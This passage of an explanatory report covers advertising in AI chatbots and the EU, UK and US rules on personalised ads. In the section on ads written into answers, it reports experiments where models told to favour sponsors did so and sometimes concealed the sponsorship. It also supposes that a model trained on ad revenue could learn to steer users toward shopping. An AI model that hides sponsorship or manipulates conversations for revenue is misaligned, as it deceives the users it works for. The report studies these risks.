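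Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that accounts representing poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive ads. The odds fell by about 2% for every additional $1,000 of median household income. At that rate, if two neighbourhoods' median incomes differed by $50,000, the odds for the richer one would be a little over a third of the odds for the poorer one, although the rounding of the 2% figure alone allows anything from 28% to 47%. The researchers found no significant difference by race, but considered their sample too small to settle the question.

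The study can't show what caused the income gap. Advertisers may have chosen particular areas, the system may have predicted more interest from some accounts, or the simulated conversations may have differed. OpenAI says it can use general location, so neighbourhood income could affect ads even if nobody enters it. The gap may be wider among real users, because wealthier people can more easily pay for a plan without ads. But seeing more ads is not necessarily harmful. Retailers and information businesses placed about 57% of the ads, and the study doesn't show that poorer accounts received worse offers.

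The study supports OpenAI's description of where ads appear, since the researchers found them clearly separate from the answers. Ads appear much more often when people ask about shopping. The marketing software firm SE Ranking tried 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States and found ads on 26% of them, according to Search Engine Land's *Study*. About one ad in seven was for the wrong topic. It is harder to defend those ads as useful on the grounds that they match what someone is doing.

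### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Google has concentrated its chatbot ads on search. It said in May 2025 that ads in AI Mode, its conversational search service, could appear below an answer or within it. In January 2026 it said it had no current plans for ads in its separate Gemini chatbot app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). SE Ranking found ads on 29% of commercial queries in AI Mode, slightly more than in ChatGPT. The label on an ad within an answer still shows that someone paid for it, but the reader has to keep track of which sentences are advice and which are advertising.

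Meta uses people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to help choose the posts and ads they see elsewhere on its apps. It announced the change in October 2025, to take effect on 16 December. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not target ads using conversations about subjects such as religion, health, sexual orientation or politics. The change did not apply at first in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

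With this arrangement, the chatbot's answer may be entirely free of commercial influence, because nothing has to be sold during the conversation. But the person is less likely to notice the connection between the conversation and the ad. If an ad for meal kits appears under her question about recipes, she can guess why. If she talks to Meta AI about her loneliness on Sunday and sees an ad for a dating app on Instagram on Wednesday, the "sponsored" label identifies it as an ad but doesn't show that the conversation prompted it. Whether this happens depends partly on whether Meta classifies loneliness as a health topic, which is not obvious.

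Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, said in February 2026 that it would not put ads next to Claude's conversations or let advertisers influence its answers. It argued that ads would be out of place because people often discuss personal matters with Claude or use it for work that needs concentration. It also argued that advertising creates the wrong incentive even when the ads are separate from the answers. If someone says she is sleeping badly, an assistant without ads can just explore the likely causes, but a company that earns money from ads has a reason to use the conversation to sell her something.

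Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, so it loses less by refusing ads than a company that depends on free users would. More than 90% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, according to The Decoder. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that Anthropic's refusal is temporary, because running costs will rise and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also changed his mind about ads.

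### When the chatbot writes the ad into its answer

Brian Jay Tang, Kang Shin and three colleagues ran the best-known experiment on ads inside answers, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024). They built a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its replies, and split 179 people among versions with no ads, unlabelled ads and labelled ads. Participants then rated how strongly they felt that the chatbot was advertising to them or trying to manipulate them.

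*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports that many participants didn't recognise ads in chatbot answers, even when the answers carried a disclosure. An early version of the paper reported that people rated answers with unlabelled ads more highly, but a later version found no significant difference in preference. With about 60 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around half a standard deviation or more, so it can't show that people like unlabelled ads or that they are indifferent to them.

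Adding ads lowered the chatbot's scores by at most 3% on certain benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities. This is reassuring about its general ability, but less so about its advice. If two prams are equally good and one costs $200 more, a chatbot that always recommends the expensive one could do just as well on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and its answer would read just as smoothly.

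More recent studies test this conflict directly. According to a summary by Pouryousef and colleagues, *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), by Addison Wu and others, found that models told to prioritise sponsors favoured the sponsored products and sometimes concealed the sponsorship. *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma, examined models that make choices for a user. Such models are usually less likely to pick an option labelled "sponsored", but this effect was weaker when their instructions said they worked for a booking platform.

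A company can profit by instructing a chatbot to favour products that earn it higher commissions. Suppose a travel site earns a 5% commission on a $120 hotel room and 20% on a similar one at $150. It makes $6 on the cheaper room and $30 on the other. If the chatbot steers a traveller to the second room, the site earns $24 more and the traveller pays $30 more. The experiments show that a model may follow such an instruction, but they don't show how many companies give one. Researchers designed all the ads used in the experiments.

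A company could also create the conflict without instructing the model. At launch, ChatGPT's ads cost $60 per 1,000 impressions, or 6 cents each. If OpenAI rewarded the chat model for ad revenue, an answer that led to two more shopping questions, each with an ad, could bring in an extra 12 cents. The model might then learn to steer conversations towards shopping, much as the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to win good ratings in harmful ways. OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness, not for time spent. To keep answers independent, OpenAI would have to run ads on separate systems and also exclude ad revenue from the model's training and from the tests it uses to choose between models.

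### Paid links that AI agents read

Some paid content reaches chatbots without the chatbot developer's involvement. AI agents use outside tools to search, compare prices or book things, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A tool's operator can put a paid link in the results, and the model may or may not include it in its reply to the user.

In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues tested 101,363 public servers that offer such tools. Only 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 of those returned ads when the team queried them. Of the 6,499 ads the team checked, only 9.3% had an explicit label such as "sponsored", and 42% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the team looked for. About 65% of the links hid their destination.

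Many of these were affiliate links, which pay the operator a commission if someone buys, though the tool might have recommended the same product anyway. The team also found that the ads changed when a query on the same subject showed an intention to buy, but each tool's disclosures stayed the same. The team measured what the tools sent to the agent, so it doesn't know how often users received the ads or learned that someone had paid for them. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard marker for each paid item, which an app could show to the user regardless of what the model writes.

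### Hitzig's warning and OpenAI's position

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as the ad test began, explained her objections in the *New York Times*. She does not think advertising is immoral, but she worries that people told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden agenda, creating "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". She compares OpenAI to Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then gradually abandoned those promises as its advertising business grew.

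OpenAI says that ads pay for wider access to ChatGPT and don't affect its answers, and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. In March 2026 it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads. It gave no figures, and the test had been running for less than seven weeks. Early satisfaction among users also doesn't address Hitzig's worry about what a company will do after years of depending on ad revenue.

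In the months since ads began, OpenAI has continued to label them, keep them separate from answers, exclude them from sensitive topics and offer ad-free options. It has also added customer lists, a tracking pixel and ads during image generation. Its help page now covers ads for people who aren't logged in, whereas the original test was limited to logged-in adults. Zach Edwards, a co-founder of the research company DecryptAds, told 404 Media that OpenAI was introducing unwelcome changes gradually so that users would tolerate them, as large companies do when they start making money from their audience.

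There is little outside evidence on whether ads affect ChatGPT's answers. A marketing firm's study in the Star-Telegram found that the brands ChatGPT recommended most often, such as Ergobaby for baby carriers, had not bought the ads below those answers. This fits OpenAI's claim that ads don't affect answers, but it doesn't show whether buying ads would have earned a brand more recommendations. Researchers could test that by asking the same questions before and after a brand starts advertising, and comparing any change with the change for similar brands that never advertise. If ChatGPT recommended a brand in 20% of answers, about 6,400 answers in each period would usually be enough to detect a rise to 22%.

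The evidence for each risk comes from quite different settings.

| Risk | Where researchers have found it |
|---|---|
| Poorer people see more ads | ChatGPT, using simulated accounts |
| An ad system receives data about visits to sensitive pages | Websites with OpenAI's pixel, according to one researcher |
| AI agents receive paid links without a label | Public tools, though the effect on users is unknown |
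| People fail to notice ads within answers | An experimental chatbot |
| A model favours a sponsor and hides the sponsorship | Experiments in which researchers told models to favour sponsors |
| Someone who discloses a gambling problem receives casino ads | A workshop scenario |

The gambling scenario comes from *Queering the Audits* (2026), in which four workshop participants imagined how an ad-supported chatbot could harm queer users. They also feared that it might show these users ads for conversion therapy. OpenAI's exclusions are meant to prevent ads near mental health conversations, but an exclusion that covers only the current conversation would not stop an ad in a later chat about football. Researchers could test whether this happens by using simulated accounts that mention a gambling problem in one chat and ask about sport in the next, with personalisation switched on.

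## What the law restricts

OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about mental health under its own policy, which it can change. Laws are more binding, but each covers only part of the process. Some limit the data a company may use to choose an ad, and some protect a particular audience, mainly children. Others forbid certain persuasion techniques, and a few set standards for what happens to a company's customers. A company that obeys every rule about data can therefore still lead people to buy things they regret.

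### Children and sensitive data

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, bans two kinds of targeting. Online platforms may not use profiling to choose ads for someone they know "with reasonable certainty" is a minor, or use profiling based on sensitive data to choose ads for anyone. *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Kennedy van der Laan, gives health and ethnic origin as examples of sensitive data, and the legal list also includes religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The user's consent does not lift either ban. A platform can still show a 15-year-old an ad for football boots next to a football video if it chooses the ad based on the page's content.

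The bans cover only online platforms, meaning services that publish what their users post, such as social networks and marketplaces. They do not cover a betting site that chooses promotions for its own customers. It is less clear how the definition applies to a chatbot, which answers one person in private.

The list of sensitive data also leaves out much of what makes people vulnerable to an ad, such as debt, unemployment and a habit of late-night shopping. But it can cover inferred facts, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data counts as sensitive if it indirectly reveals something like a person's sexual orientation. An embedding that encodes a pregnancy might therefore fall under the ban, though a regulator would probably have to test whether pregnant women receive different ads.

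### Consent, or paying to refuse

European law also controls how companies collect and use personal data. The ePrivacy Directive requires sites to get consent before they store or read most advertising cookies on someone's device. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, and it gives people an absolute right to object to profiling for direct marketing.

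In July 2023 the Court of Justice held that Meta could not rely on its own business interests to personalise ads without consent. It added that users who refuse must have an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta responded that November by letting Europeans either accept personalised ads or pay €9.99 a month on the web for Facebook and Instagram without ads, a choice critics call "pay or consent".

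The dispute is about whether people choose freely when refusal costs money. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded that large platforms would in most cases fail to get valid consent if they offered only a choice between consenting and paying. A year later the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, for not offering a less personalised version of the service. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would give users the option to share less data and see less personalised ads. The UK regulator has been more accepting. In September 2025 it welcomed a similar subscription there, priced at £2.99 a month on the web.

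EFF's *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026) calls for a ban on "pay-for-privacy schemes" and for legal recognition of automatic browser or phone signals that refuse tracking. Either measure would make tracking easier to refuse, but neither would limit what a company does with the data of someone who agrees. The company could still time an offer for the hour when a customer who clicked "accept" tends to overspend.

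### Manipulative techniques

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

To prove manipulation, a regulator has to establish several things:

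1. The system used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. They made a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities also applies only where there is distorted behaviour and significant harm. Both bans can apply even if the company did not intend the harm, so a system that detects a weakness by itself is not automatically exempt.

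The harm threshold excludes most advertising. A customer who regrets buying a €60 coat has probably not suffered significant harm, while one who gambles away her savings probably has. The Act's preamble allows for harm that builds up over time, so many small losses might qualify, but it also says that common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative. The third point is also difficult to prove, because that means proving lift, and the company is the party most likely to have run a holdout test.

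The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer law from 2005, has a lower threshold because it requires no proof of significant harm. It forbids misleading and aggressive practices, including undue influence, that lead an average consumer to buy something they would not otherwise buy. If a practice mainly affects a vulnerable group, and the trader could have foreseen this, a court considers its effect on an average member of that group.

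### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing that directive. According to the explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal stems from a mandate to tackle problems including online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes". The new law would be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, whereas each of the 27 countries must put a directive into national law. It would keep the existing bans on misleading and aggressive practices and add new rules, including some on "unfair personalisation".

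Article 12 would extend the DSA's two advertising bans to all traders. It would also bind companies that provide advertising services along the supply chain, according to *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026), a guide by the Irish law firm William Fry. The recitals, which explain a law but are not binding, extend the restrictions to personalised recommendations and rankings, including those made by chatbots. An online pharmacy that used a woman's past orders to recommend pregnancy vitamins would probably have to stop. Platforms already subject to the DSA's bans would stay under that law.

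Article 13 would ban personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Student and senior discounts would remain legal. Neither article would require traders to process extra data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable.

The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 of the proposal does not, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out. An adult's vulnerability therefore matters under the new pricing rule but not the new advertising rule.

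The revised general rules may fill part of the gap, because they define vulnerability to include "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as age or disability. In *The Digital Fairness Act*, written for British technology companies, techUK complains that the Commission has not clarified what the phrase covers.

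The penalties would depend on who brings the case. Under a companion proposal, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It could act only against larger firms, and only if the practice harmed consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, together holding two-thirds of the EU's population. In other cases, national law would have to set a maximum fine of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. If a company had €10 billion in worldwide sales, including €1 billion in those countries, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million, while the maximum under national law could be as low as €40 million.

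None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) notes that they have no timetable. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation came into force.

Privacy advocates think the proposal does too little. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A Missed Opportunity"), calls it patchwork that leaves Europeans unprotected against online tracking and the trade in their data. Some members of the European Parliament object that it relies on off switches for addictive features. The Parliament's Social Democrats want recommendations to be non-personalised by default, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*.

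Industry groups think the Digital Fairness Act repeats existing law. Peters (2026) makes this complaint in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, written for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body. Apple, Google and TikTok had argued much the same in the public consultation, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025). They are partly right, since undue influence is already illegal, but Article 12 would cover betting sites, news sites and shops that the DSA's bans do not reach.

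In medianet's *iab kritisiert Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the vice-president of IAB Austria, which represents online advertisers, makes the more specific objection that a company required to recognise customers' emotional distress would need to collect "exactly those sensitive data" that the GDPR protects. This is a good argument against making every shop monitor its customers' moods, but it is much weaker when applied to a company that already scores customers by how much an offer will make them spend.

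### The UK's approach to chatbots and agents

The UK kept its own versions of the GDPR and the cookie rules after leaving the EU. On 13 November 2026 its data protection regulator, the ICO, published *AdTech 3.0* after reviewing outside research and consulting advertisers, publishers and technology companies. The ICO concluded that language models and AI agents do not create new data protection requirements for advertising, though they change how companies have to meet the existing ones.

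A company that lets an AI agent run a campaign remains responsible for how the agent uses personal data. If someone withdraws consent, every company in the supply chain should be told. A business that buys an AI tool needs evidence of what data goes into it, and can't rely on a supplier's label or a promise in a contract. Companies also need to know which inferences affect the choice of ad, and whether they involve sensitive data.

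The ICO says people should be able to recognise an ad in a chatbot and understand how their prompts or earlier conversations affected it. By that standard, if Meta chooses an Instagram ad because of a chatbot conversation three days earlier, a "sponsored" label is not enough. The ICO also sees possible benefits, because some new systems involve fewer intermediaries or use less detailed data. Its report applies existing law and adds no rules, but it will inform a forthcoming code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

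### Rules in the United States

American law relies more on opting out. About twenty states have general privacy laws, and most let people refuse targeted advertising. California also requires companies to honour an automatic refusal sent by the browser. Maryland goes further and bans both the sale of sensitive data and targeted ads to anyone the company knows or should know is under 18. Federal law requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13.

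Most state laws define targeted advertising as ads based on what people do on other companies' sites and apps. Ads that a company chooses using only its own records fall outside this definition, so these laws don't give its customers a right to opt out of them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices in most industries. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. This unfairness test is one of the few rules based on outcomes, and it applies regardless of where the data came from. Meta's agreement to even out who sees housing ads is also based on outcomes, but it concerns discrimination rather than persuasion.

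Much of the enforcement has concerned data sharing. In 2023 the FTC barred GoodRx, a discount service for prescription drugs, from sharing users' health data for advertising. In July 2025 Healthline, a health website, agreed to pay $1.55 million after California's attorney general alleged that it kept sharing readers' data with advertisers after the readers had opted out. The data included article titles that suggested a reader had a serious illness. Gambling regulators have more direct power over promotions, and several states are using it to examine how betting companies choose who gets them.

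### A shop that knows who overspends

An online clothes shop keeps records of when its adult customers buy, how much they spend and what they return. It trains a model to find the customers who will spend most after receiving an offer, and emails them a 20% discount at 11 p.m. The model has learned to pick people who overspend late at night. The shop buys no outside data and uses no data on the sensitive list. The table shows how the main rules apply.

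| Rule | Does it reach the shop? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| DSA advertising bans | No | The shop is not an online platform, and its customers are adults |
| EU consent rules for cookies and email | Mostly no | Purchase records need no advertising cookie, and a shop may email customers about similar products if they can opt out |
| GDPR right to object | Yes, if a customer uses it | The shop must then stop profiling her for marketing |
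| AI Act bans | Probably not | Few customers will suffer significant harm |
| EU law on unfair practices | Possibly | A court could call the timing undue influence |
| Digital Fairness Act, advertising | No | The customers are adults and the data is not sensitive |
| Digital Fairness Act, pricing | Possibly | The discount is a personalised price |
| US state opt-outs | Generally no | The shop uses only its own records |
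| FTC rule on unfairness | Possibly | The FTC would have to prove substantial injury |

The proposed pricing rule is the hardest to apply. Kennedy van der Laan describes it as a ban on *higher* personalised prices, which would not cover discounts. But Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a ban on any personalised price that is reasonably likely to cause harm, and a discount can harm someone by leading her to spend money she can't spare.

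The shop would also have to know with reasonable certainty that the customer was vulnerable. If 300 of the 1,000 people the model picks overspend, the shop can be only 30% sure that any one of them will. A model trained on revenue never labels anyone as vulnerable. If a more careful shop built a second model to identify overspenders so that it could leave them alone, it might gain the knowledge that makes it liable. The proposal could therefore discourage companies from finding out whom they are hurting.

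The general rules on unfair practices avoid this problem because they depend on what the trader could reasonably have foreseen. According to William Fry, courts could also order a company under the proposal to disclose how it designed its interface and what effect the design has. This might include the results of the shop's own tests. The court would still have to decide whether a weakness for late-night shopping is a circumstance "of such gravity" as to impair someone's judgment.

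A casino that did the same thing would face more legal risk. Gambling disorder is a recognised illness, so a model that in effect picks out people who have it may be using health data, and their losses are more likely to count as significant harm. In the United States, the lawsuit against DraftKings instead alleges that the company should have told customers how it used AI.

### Whether the existing rules work

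The clearest compliance failures involve consent. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined consent pop-ups on 680 popular UK websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements. In its experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first page raised the share who consented by 22 to 23 percentage points. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) tested 560 European sites and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them. On 27 sites, the pop-up recorded consent from people who had refused. Both audits date from the GDPR's first years, so pop-ups may have improved since.

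The DSA has changed the targeting options that some platforms offer advertisers. In June 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in Europe target people by their membership of LinkedIn groups, after campaigners complained that this membership could reveal sensitive traits. However, a change in targeting options doesn't show what the delivery system has learned. The ban on profiling minors also depends on platforms knowing which users are minors, and children can give a false date of birth.

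The best measurement of a ban's side effects comes from YouTube, which stopped personalising ads on children's videos in January 2020 after a settlement with the FTC. *COPPAcalypse?*, by Johnson, Lin and colleagues, found that the affected channels produced 13% less content afterwards and their views fell by 22%. YouTube also removed features such as comments from these videos, so the loss of personalised ads was not the only cause. In 2023 Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, disputed YouTube's compliance. It bought ads aimed at people with particular interests and reported that YouTube had placed them on children's videos. Google denied that it had personalised the ads.

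### The cost to advertisers

Industry groups argue that further restrictions would cost businesses a great deal, and some evidence supports them. Goldfarb and Tucker (2011), in *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, estimated that after Europe's early privacy rules took effect, banner ads there became about 65% less effective at changing what people said they intended to buy. The study did not measure actual purchases, and the ads were far simpler than today's. More recent experiments, in which advertisers on Meta lost data from other companies' sites, also found substantial costs.

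The Commission expects its proposals to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*. That is about €30 for each person in the EU, but the estimate covers the whole package, including rules on hidden fees and subscriptions, so it can't be compared with the cost of restricting ads.

Those cost estimates also concern much broader losses of data than Article 12 would cause. Advertisers could still profile adults by what they buy, read and click, as long as they avoided the sensitive categories, so the clothes shop would lose no data.
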